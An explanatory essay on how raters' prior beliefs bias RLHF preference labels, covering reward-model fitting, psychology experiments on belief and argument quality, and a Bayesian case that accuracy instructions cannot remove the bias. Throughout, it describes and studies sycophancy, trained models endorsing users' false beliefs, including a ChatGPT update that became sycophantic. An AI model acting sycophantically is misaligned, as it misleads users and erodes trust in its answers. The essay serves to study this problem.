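# Agreement bias in human preference labels, and why asking raters for accuracy does not remove it

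## How preference labels are made and what agreement bias means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where they cannot write a rule for a good answer, as with advice, explanation or conversation. A person, called the rater, reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers and picks the best one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Agreement bias occurs when a rater judges an answer to be better than its quality warrants because it matches a belief.

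Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to a prompt a single score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of a longer training process. For much of mathematics and coding, developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. They also use AI models as judges. How much the latest systems rely on human labels rather than AI labels is unknown, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

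### From a choice to a label

Suppose a user writes that people use only ten percent of their brains and asks how to train the rest. A rater who also believes this has to choose between two equally long, clear and friendly answers. The first accepts the claim and offers exercises for the unused ninety percent. The second explains that people use virtually the whole brain, then suggests some ways to learn better.

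Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the term "mixed pair" for a comparison like this, in which one answer endorses the user's mistaken view and the other corrects it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used such pairs in an experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions, wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment, and had crowdworkers choose between a persuasive answer that agreed and one that explained the error. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up.

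Commercial labelling is less controlled. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set would produce roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the writer of a prompt meant.

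*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an Anthropic project in which the same crowdworkers wrote messages to the model and labeled its replies. After each message, the worker saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. When the team first vetted its workforce, roughly 20 prolific workers accounted for about 80 percent of the data, so one worker's mistaken belief could affect thousands of labels.

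Both projects asked for truthfulness in some form, but neither used a pure accuracy criterion, meaning an explicit instruction or rating scale that asks the rater to judge whether an answer is correct. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. However, they did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. OpenAI asked its contractors to consider truthfulness, but to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations.

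A preference label records very little of what the rater thought. Some interfaces offer a five-point or eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but developers commonly reduce the result to a winner and a loser before training. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice, so it would be the same whether a rater picked the ten-percent answer for its content, its exercises or its opening sentence. Lambert warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", because the chosen answer is only the best of those offered, and all of them may be wrong.

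### From labels to a reward

To turn many separate choices into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a reward, *r*, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the ten-percent answer has a reward of 2 and the whole-brain answer has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose the ten-percent answer. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards would give an even split.

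To fit the reward model to the raters' choices, the training procedure computes a penalty for each label, −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected answer), and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the chosen answer already leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31. If it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. When 73 raters in 100 have picked the ten-percent answer, the rewards that best fit their choices put that answer ahead by 1, whether or not its claim about the brain is true.

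The reward model then scores answers that no rater has seen. To test whether it could also predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, training reward models on the labels from four and testing them on the remaining one. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the held-out group's choices, against 72.4 percent for the contractors whose labels they had trained on. So a reward model learns largely what raters have in common, as its makers intend, but that can include widespread misconceptions.

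In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Any bias in the reward model can therefore affect answers very different from those in the original comparisons, and optimisation may strengthen that bias.

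### Agreement with the rater, the user and other raters

Self-agreement is the match between an answer and the rater's own belief. User-agreement is the match between an answer and the view expressed in the prompt, whoever wrote the prompt. In the brain example, both favour the ten-percent answer because the user and the rater share the mistake. They favour different answers when the user's and rater's beliefs differ, and only self-agreement applies when the prompt expresses no view.

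| View in the prompt | Rater's belief | Answer that matches the rater | Answer that matches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | Ten percent (rater wrote the prompt) | Ten-percent | Ten-percent |
| Ten percent | Ten percent (someone else wrote the prompt) | Ten-percent | Ten-percent |
| Ten percent | Whole brain | Whole-brain | Ten-percent |
| Whole brain | Ten percent | Ten-percent | Whole-brain |
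| None; the user only asks | Ten percent | Ten-percent | Neither |

A rater who knows that people use the whole brain and still picks the ten-percent answer cannot be doing so out of self-agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a rater may favour the reply that feels more supportive or that saves the user embarrassment. But self-agreement can lead a rater who believes the ten-percent claim to favour an answer that wrongly contradicts the user, if the prompt correctly states that people use the whole brain.

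Agreement bias is the extra credit a rater gives an answer for matching their own belief. A choice that matches the rater's belief isn't necessarily biased. For example, a rater who knows how the brain works and chooses the whole-brain answer has produced a good label. To detect the bias, a researcher has to hold the answers fixed and vary the belief, or account for the other differences between the answers.

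When the author of a prompt also judges the answers, the labelling is author-coupled, and self-agreement and user-agreement normally coincide. Anthropic's helpfulness data is author-coupled, as are votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better reply. Ordinary product feedback can be too. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent raters, but they do not test this. Independent raters would not help much when they share the user's mistake, as in the second row of the table, and they will often share it when the mistake is a common misconception.

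Inter-rater agreement, which is separate from agreement bias, is the rate at which different raters give the same label. Developers treat it as a sign of quality. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports 72 percent agreement among the people who labelled its training data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

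A high rate of agreement between raters does not protect against agreement bias, since raters who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer. Some quality filters could make the bias worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human labels, gathered three to five judgements on each comparison and kept the three closest to one another. In the brain example, if four raters believed the ten-percent claim and one knew it was false, such a rule would probably discard the one informed judgement.

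Checks on a single rater's consistency can also miss false beliefs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that RLHF assumes raters have preferences about the answers and that the labelling task captures them. They propose repeating and rewording questions to find raters whose choices are unstable. These tests can expose a rater who is guessing, but one with a settled false belief would give the same answer every time and look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that two raters can each be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

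### Sycophancy as a behaviour of the model

Agreement bias occurs in raters, while sycophancy is a trained model's tendency to endorse a user's view when it should correct or qualify it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) stress this last condition in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, because a model should agree with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes the same distinction with an arithmetic example. A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is being sycophantic, while agreement with the claim that the result is 6 is genuine. The study includes only cases in which the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy.

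Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average rate at which a model's answers endorse the false view conveyed in a prompt. This definition does not include the rater. A model in use receives the user's words but no information about what the people who labelled its training data believed, so self-agreement can produce sycophancy only indirectly. If raters tend to share the views in the prompts they judge, their labels reward agreement with the user. If the prompts are neutral, the same raters reward the ten-percent claim itself, and the model will probably repeat this popular error to everyone, including people who never raised it, which is inaccuracy rather than sycophancy.

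A model's sycophancy also doesn't prove that its raters were biased. It may come from earlier stages of training or from AI judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a small average tilt towards agreeable answers in three sets of human labels. Showing that raters are biased requires evidence that a rater's belief changes the label when the answers stay the same. If it does, we also need to know whether asking the rater to judge accuracy prevents this. The instruction may well discourage someone who knows the facts from choosing the ten-percent answer out of kindness, but someone who believes the claim can follow the instruction exactly and still choose that answer.

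## How prior beliefs change judgements of quality

Psychologists were studying whether people can judge the quality of evidence separately from its conclusion long before developers trained AI systems on human ratings. In a typical experiment, researchers find out what people believe about an issue, show them evidence or arguments for each side and ask how good each one is. These experiments involve no user to please, so if participants rate one side more favourably, the bias reflects agreement with their own beliefs rather than a user's.

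### Studies with welcome and unwelcome results

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) tested 48 undergraduates with strong views on the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. After reading about each study's method and some criticisms of it, the students rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

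In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives their average ratings of how well each study was carried out.

| Study's result | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Death penalty does not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

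In a 1979 experiment, death penalty supporters rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Opponents rated both studies poorly, so their bias came more from marking down the unwelcome result than from marking up the welcome one.

Lord and colleagues also reported that the students came away with more extreme views, but later research has given that finding less support. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate people more extreme. Guess and Coppock point out that the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents tended to move slightly towards the evidence. The corrected estimates in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* imply that reading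 two studies for deterrence instead of two against it shifted supporters by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale and opponents by about 0.2. So people can rate a study poorly and still learn from it, but a preference label would record only the low rating.

Scientific training does not remove the bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, gave research reports to graduate students in the sciences and to practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over parapsychology. Both groups rated a report more highly when it agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. Preference labels are usually general judgements. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers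 to referee manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. The reviewers marked down results that went against their own theoretical views, and they often disagreed with one another.

These comparisons show that the two sides differ, but not which side is judging fairly. *Of preferences and priors* describes four experiments, with 4,010 participants in total, that include a benchmark for this. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, so the result could not affect their ratings. Others already knew the result, and their ratings shifted depending on whether it was the result they wanted and, separately, whether it was the one they had expected. Whether it is irrational to let expectations affect judgements of quality is a separate question.

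*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants to estimate the typical size of the bias. It included only experiments that used closely matched information, such as two reports of one study with opposite results. The average correlation between political agreement and a favourable rating was 0.245, which is a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. This is a moderate effect, and agreement would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. The average covers quite different tasks, since some participants judged a study's method while others said whether they approved of a policy or a politician's behaviour.

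### How an unwelcome argument loses marks

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this idea into a model with definite steps:

1. A person reads an argument, and related memories come to mind automatically, including the person's own beliefs about the issue.
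2. If the argument fits those beliefs, the person goes straight on to judge it.
3. If the argument conflicts with them, the person first searches memory for anything that tells against its premises or its conclusion.
4. The person combines whatever has come to mind with other considerations and decides how strong the argument is.

Readers therefore raise objections to arguments they disagree with that they would not raise if they agreed. This can happen even when they don't want a particular answer. Edwards and Smith leave open whether a motive prompts the search for objections, and someone who honestly checks only the claims that sound wrong would show the same pattern.

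They tested the model on 54 University of Michigan students who had stated their beliefs four to six weeks earlier. The students read 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be executed. The opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person cannot commit another crime. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7 and were told to judge whether the conclusion followed, not whether it was true.

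On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the arguments against their position about half as strong as the arguments for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments on those issues. Reading time averaged only about 12 seconds across all arguments, so the extra scrutiny took little time.

Afterwards, the students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion listed more objections to it than those who agreed. On three issues they also wrote down significantly more thoughts overall. This counts against the simpler explanation that people just have more arguments for their own side in memory. In that case, they should think of about as many points whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

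The evidence for the process is incomplete. The students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so the objections they listed may not be the ones that lowered their ratings. Neither ratings nor reading times differed significantly for two issues, the execution of minors convicted of murder and blood alcohol checks. Edwards and Smith also found that the size and form of the bias depended on whether people felt strongly about the issue.

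In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 participants. People rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent roughly four to seven seconds longer on opposing arguments, and mostly listed objections to them. When they could choose what to read, they tended to pick sources on their own side. People with weak views or little political knowledge showed little or no bias. This suggests that better-informed raters will not necessarily be fairer, since knowledge also helps people find objections.

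Ditto and colleagues left Taber and Lodge's experiments out of their average because the arguments on each side differed substantially in content. This difference makes the size of the bias harder to measure, but it does not easily explain why each side preferred its own arguments. If one side had better arguments, readers on both sides should have rated them higher.

### Belief compared with argument quality

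Bias in ratings matters less if real differences in quality affect the ratings much more. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured the effects of prior belief and argument quality in the same people. In three experiments, participants rated how strongly they believed eight political claims (for example, that abortion should be legal) and rated the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments summarised the case given on an educational website that presents both sides. In the first two experiments, the bad arguments used weak evidence and fallacies, such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity.

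Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but the largest effect of belief was greater than the largest effect of quality. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ratio of these effects was about 2.5 to 1 in an earlier version of this work. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on the published paper, gives a ratio of roughly 3 to 1 for the first experiment.

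Asking people for their beliefs first might have encouraged them to rate the arguments to match. According to Hedrih, half the participants in the second experiment therefore rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were much the same.

The bad arguments in the third experiment either appealed to an authority or were inconsistent, giving evidence both for and against their own conclusion. Hedrih reports that the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each inconsistent argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. The evidence was almost the same in both versions, so its quality can hardly explain the difference in ratings.

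In the 2024 follow-up, 152 Americans rated arguments, each 75 words long, on a six-point scale. One inconsistent argument defended legal abortion on grounds of women's health, then objected that abortion treats human lives as disposable, and concluded that it should stay legal. The matching appeal to authority relied on Joe Biden's support for abortion rights. Participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority.

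The raters had scored their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale, from "extremely false" to "extremely true". For each step towards "true", the average rating rose by 0.30 points for an argument supporting the claim and fell by 0.35 points for an argument opposing it. The average change is 0.325 points per step, or 1.95 points over the scale's six steps.

These averages can be used to estimate roughly how one person would compare two arguments with opposite conclusions. Someone one step above the neutral midpoint would rate the supporting argument 0.30 points higher than a neutral person would and the opposing one 0.35 points lower, a gap of 0.65. The table compares this gap with the effect of quality, assuming that a neutral person would rate equally good arguments for each side the same. A positive number means that the person would rate the worse argument higher.

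| Strength of belief | Head start for the side the person believes | Inconsistent argument for that side against a good one for the other | Appeal to authority for that side against a good argument for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from neutral | 0.65 | −0.14 | −0.80 |
| Two steps | 1.30 | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Three steps (end of the scale) | 1.95 | +1.16 | +0.50 |

On these figures, a mild believer would still prefer the better argument, though only narrowly when the worse one is inconsistent. A firm believer would prefer an incoherent argument for the favoured side to a better one against it, and a believer at the very end of the scale would prefer even a bare appeal to authority. This is an extrapolation, because the participants rated one argument per claim and never chose between two.

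The "three times" ratio depends on how large a gap in quality the researchers created, so it is not a fixed property of human judgement. It compares the effect of that gap with the difference between people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the 2024 experiment, the belief effect was about 1.3 times the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority, but about 2.5 times the gap between good and inconsistent arguments. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality might well have had the larger effect.

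The same research group ran another replication for *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), with 112 participants who rated how well the evidence supported each conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, while moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed the rating by 1.2 points, about 1.8 times as much.

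This experiment also tested another possible explanation, that a welcome argument seems stronger because it reminds readers of supporting facts, which they then treat as part of the argument. If so, they should later falsely remember reading those facts. A surprise memory test found a small effect of this kind for inconsistent arguments and none for good ones, so false memory can't explain a bias that affected both. The test did not measure whether people looked harder for faults in unwelcome arguments, so it doesn't rule out Edwards and Smith's account.

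### What belief leaves intact

People in these experiments could tell good arguments from bad ones, including when they had strong beliefs. The 2024 and 2025 replications both tested whether belief made participants less sensitive to quality and found no sign that it did. Belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reported in a conference talk, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. This result appeared only when they reduced the ratings to two categories and used a different statistical model, so it may depend on the method of analysis.

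If belief raises a rater's score by a similar amount for every argument whose conclusion they agree with, the effect should largely cancel out when they compare two answers with the same conclusion. A rater who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains could still pick the clearer of two answers that say so, or the clearer of two that deny it. But when one answer says so and the other denies it, the belief raises the score of only the first. The rater's labels could therefore look sensible on most comparisons and still be biased on the ones that matter most for sycophancy.

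### From political arguments to factual answers

Most of these experiments used political issues, while many of the questions people ask AI systems have a correct answer. Some of the findings probably carry over, since whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, although a politically charged one. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading the research report. Those whose prediction matched the result rated the method more highly and thought the findings more important. Edwards and Smith's process would also apply to an ordinary misconception. A rater who believes the ten-percent claim might readily accept an answer that repeats it, but look for objections to an answer that denies it.

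The bias may not be the same size for factual beliefs as for political ones. Political beliefs often come with strong feelings and loyalties, and the bias was weak or absent in people who did not hold firm views. Few people are as attached to the ten-percent claim as they are to a position on abortion. A rater who has only heard the claim somewhere may change their mind while reading a good explanation and then choose the correct answer. The political experiments could not easily produce that result, because 75 words will rarely change someone's mind about abortion. But some factual beliefs, such as those about vaccines or diet, may be as deeply held as political ones.

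Factual answers also differ from the political arguments in how raters can detect flaws. The good and bad political arguments differed in ways that a careful reader could see on the page, such as a contradiction or a missing reason. A false factual answer can be as coherent and well written as a true one. A rater can sometimes look up a date or check a calculation, which may expose a mistake regardless of what the rater believed at first. When neither answer has a visible flaw and the rater does not check them, the rater's existing belief may be the only basis for choosing between them.

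The format of the task matters too. Nearly all these participants rated arguments on a scale, while a preference label usually comes from a direct comparison. Seeing two answers together might help a rater notice a contradiction they would otherwise miss. It might also lead the rater to pick whichever answer has the conclusion that sounds right. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did compare answers directly, but the misconceptions were not their own, so the study did not test how people judge a correction of their own mistake.

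## Why an honest judgement of accuracy still tracks belief

A rater who follows an accuracy criterion has to decide which of two answers is more likely to be correct. If they have no independent way of finding out, the decision rests partly on what they already believe. The instruction then cannot separate an answer's quality from its agreement with the rater, even if the rater is careful and has no wish to please anyone. The argument runs as follows:

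1. Under an accuracy criterion, an honest rater chooses the answer they think more likely to be correct.
2. What they think depends on their earlier beliefs as well as on what they learn from reading and checking the answers.
3. Without independent access to the truth, what they learn is often too weak to overturn a firm belief.
4. Raters cannot tell which of their firm beliefs are false.

An honest rater who firmly believes something false will often label the false answer as more accurate, and the label will not show that this is a mistake.

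Each premise is open to objection. First, a developer could ask raters how strong a case each answer makes instead of asking for an overall verdict. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, treats the strength of an argument as the change in belief it warrants. Some measures of strength factor out the prior, a person's degree of belief beforehand, so two raters with opposite beliefs could in principle give an argument the same mark. But Hahn adds that neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether an argument's premises are true. If an answer supports the ten-percent claim with an invented brain scan, its case looks strong to anyone who takes the scan to be real, and a rater who believes the claim has less reason to doubt the scan. People also find the narrower task difficult. The participants in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent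 Arguments* were supposed to rate only how well the evidence supported the conclusion, but their beliefs still affected their ratings.

Raters who set their beliefs aside and go only by what they find can make worse judgements, as Hahn and Harris (2014) explain in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. A prior belief summarises the evidence a person has already met, so discarding the belief discards that evidence too. A rater who learned in a biology course that people use the whole brain should not ignore this because an answer that says otherwise is better written.

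The premise about weak evidence is false when a quick check can settle the question. The argument therefore applies only when checking is impossible, as it was for Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, or is too slow or inconclusive.

Finally, raters have some idea of which of their beliefs are uncertain, and they could skip comparisons that depend on them or report low confidence. This would remove some errors, but a firm false belief feels much like a firm true one. Even perfectly calibrated raters, who are right about 80 percent of the beliefs they hold with 80 percent confidence, don't know which of those beliefs are false.

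### A rater who is 80 percent sure

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. If *T* means that the ten-percent claim is correct, *W* means that the whole-brain claim is correct and *E* is the new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under each claim.

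Suppose a rater is 80 percent sure of the ten-percent claim, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. Wanting to be accurate, the rater checks a health website, which says that people use the whole brain. The rater thinks a site like this would say so 75 percent of the time if it were true and 25 percent if it were false, so the evidence favours the whole-brain claim by 3 to 1. Multiplying 4/1 by 1/3 gives posterior odds of 4 to 3 for the ten-percent claim, or a probability of about 57 percent.

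Checking the claim has made this rater much less confident in the false answer, but they still think it is more likely to be correct, so they choose it. A label that records only their choice is the same as if they had never checked. Five such raters who checked independently would together have evidence of 243 to 1 for the true answer, yet all five would choose the false one.

The label reverses only if the evidence against the false answer is stronger than 4 to 1. A second, independent website of equal reliability would bring the total to 9 to 1 and cut the rater's confidence in the false answer to about 31 percent. A site that had copied the first would add nothing. A rater who started out 99 percent sure would need evidence stronger than 99 to 1. Asking for accuracy can help by encouraging raters to look for more evidence, but it does not change what they should conclude from the evidence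 they have.

### The identification problem

A developer who wants to know whether a rater's labels follow accuracy or agreement faces an identification problem, because both explanations predict the same label wherever the rater's belief is true. For example, a rater who believes that people use the whole brain would choose the answer that says so under either explanation. The predictions differ only where the rater's belief is false, and the rater cannot point out those cases because someone who recognises a belief as false no longer holds it.

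MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews the ways researchers try to prove that a judgement is biased. One is to compare people who judge the same material. If they disagree, something other than the material is affecting their judgements, but the disagreement does not show who is right, and they may all be wrong. Another is to compare judgements with the truth, where it is known. A developer can do this by mixing in questions with known answers. This gives an error rate for questions of that kind, but does not show which of the other labels are wrong. Raters may also be right most often on questions with settled answers.

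In one experiment from *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, which MacCoun summarises, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. Participants rated studies that fitted their new beliefs more favourably, and the effect was larger for strong beliefs. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, knowledge of the issues cannot explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that belief changes ratings, but it does not show whether the change is unreasonable, because a person with good grounds for a strong belief should find a conflicting study less credible.

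### Different reasons for the same label

The rater in the Bayesian example uses the prior once and gives the new evidence its full weight. A second rater might choose the same answer after examining one of the two answers more closely than the other, as Edwards and Smith found people do with arguments. A third might choose it to express support for a user or a cause, without believing it.

Unequal scrutiny can be reasonable. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines two ways someone might reject an argument that humans have immortal souls. In the first, the person reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the second, disbelief makes the person read more closely and find a real equivocation. Kelly considers the second rejection legitimate, because the flaw is as good a reason to reject the argument as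 it would be if a believer in souls had found it. Mahoney's study of journal reviewers provides an example. According to MacCoun, Mahoney had accidentally left an error in the manuscript, and reviewers were more likely to notice it when the results were unwelcome.

Raters can misjudge accuracy by missing faults in the answer they agree with. If two answers each contain two errors and a rater checks only the answer they disagree with, that answer will look worse, even though every criticism of it is correct. The rater could avoid this mistake by allowing for the unequal search. A rater who instead treats the lack of visible faults as a sign of quality counts their prior belief twice, first as a starting point and again when weighing the evidence.

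Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, propose a formula for this double counting. Let *b* be the person's confidence in a belief and *x* the true strength of some evidence, where values above 1 count against the belief. The person treats the evidence as if its strength were

$$x' = 2x \cdot \frac{(1-b)^{\gamma}}{b^{\gamma} + (1-b)^{\gamma}}$$

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the belief distorts the evidence. Someone with no leaning (*b* = 0.5) sees the evidence at its true strength. With *b* = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, a rater sees 3-to-1 evidence against the belief as 2-to-1, and so is 67 percent sure of the false answer instead of 57 percent. The table shows other raters, all given 3-to-1 evidence for the true answer.

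| Initial confidence in the false answer | Final confidence, prior used once | Evidence needed to change the label | Final confidence, prior counted twice | Evidence needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 1.5 to 1 | 36% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 57% | 4 to 1 | 67% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 9 to 1 | 86% | 18 to 1 |
| 95% | 86% | 19 to 1 | 94% | 51 to 1 |

Double counting has little effect on a rater with a mild belief, but it doubles the evidence needed by a rater who is 90 percent sure. These figures depend on the value of γ, which is illustrative, not measured. The formula also gives odd results for extreme beliefs. For a rater who is 99 percent sure, it turns 3-to-1 evidence against the belief into evidence for it, whereas Guess and Coppock found that people tended to move slightly towards the evidence.

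If raters follow Baccini and Hartmann's formula, the order in which they see evidence should affect their judgement, which can be tested. Suppose a rater starts at 50 percent on the ten-percent claim, then sees 3-to-1 evidence for it followed by equally strong evidence against it. Under Bayes' rule the two cancel out and the rater returns to 50 percent. Under the formula, with γ = 0.5, the rater ends at about 58 percent, or about 44 percent if the evidence comes in the opposite order. Such a rater might therefore favour whichever answer they read first.

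Baccini and Hartmann argue that even this pattern can be rational under certain conditions. When people consider an argument, they may also learn how well the disputed claim fits with their other beliefs, and a good fit is evidence for the claim. This defence works if the argument brings out something new about the fit. If the rater's confidence already reflected the fit, the rater is still counting the same consideration twice.

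Asking for accuracy is most likely to work on a rater who chooses an answer only to show support. On political questions, such ratings can be hard to distinguish from sincere belief. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan lists as unsettled whether politically motivated reasoning is rational and whether payment can neutralise it.

### Whether the effect is a bias

Some researchers argue that people are right to judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a reader who follows Bayes' rule but does not know how good a news source is. This reader will infer that a source is better when its reports match what the reader already expected.

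The same reasoning applies to a rater who is 80 percent sure of the ten-percent claim. Suppose the rater thinks an answer is equally likely to come from a good source, which is right 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is right half the time. If the answer endorses the claim, the rater's confidence that the source is good should rise from 50 to about 60 percent. If it says that people use the whole brain, that confidence should fall to about 34 percent. The rater still learns from the unwelcome answer, becoming only 63 percent sure of the claim, but also has a reason to trust that answer less, and could honestly give it a low rating for reliability.

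Hahn and Harris use this point to question much of the evidence for biased reasoning. In experiments like Lord and colleagues', participants know about the studies only from a description, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Two people with opposite beliefs need not find the same report equally trustworthy. Hahn and Harris accept that judging reports by existing beliefs sometimes leaves people with a false belief and a distrust of those who could correct it. They describe a simulation by Olsson in which this happens to a minority of Bayesian agents, while most converge on the truth. In their view, calling something a bias requires showing that it leads to systematic errors across a broad range of cases and that some workable alternative would be more accurate.

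*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) offers a related defence of Lord and colleagues' students. A student who assumes that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most experts disagree with the student, could attribute an unwelcome finding more to the researchers' expectations than to the effects of the death penalty. The defence needs extra assumptions of this kind because, as Jern and colleagues prove, evidence cannot push two people in opposite directions if they differ only in their prior on the disputed question and agree on how the evidence bears on it. They also cite Koehler's study as a case where people's reasoning appears consistent with normative principles.

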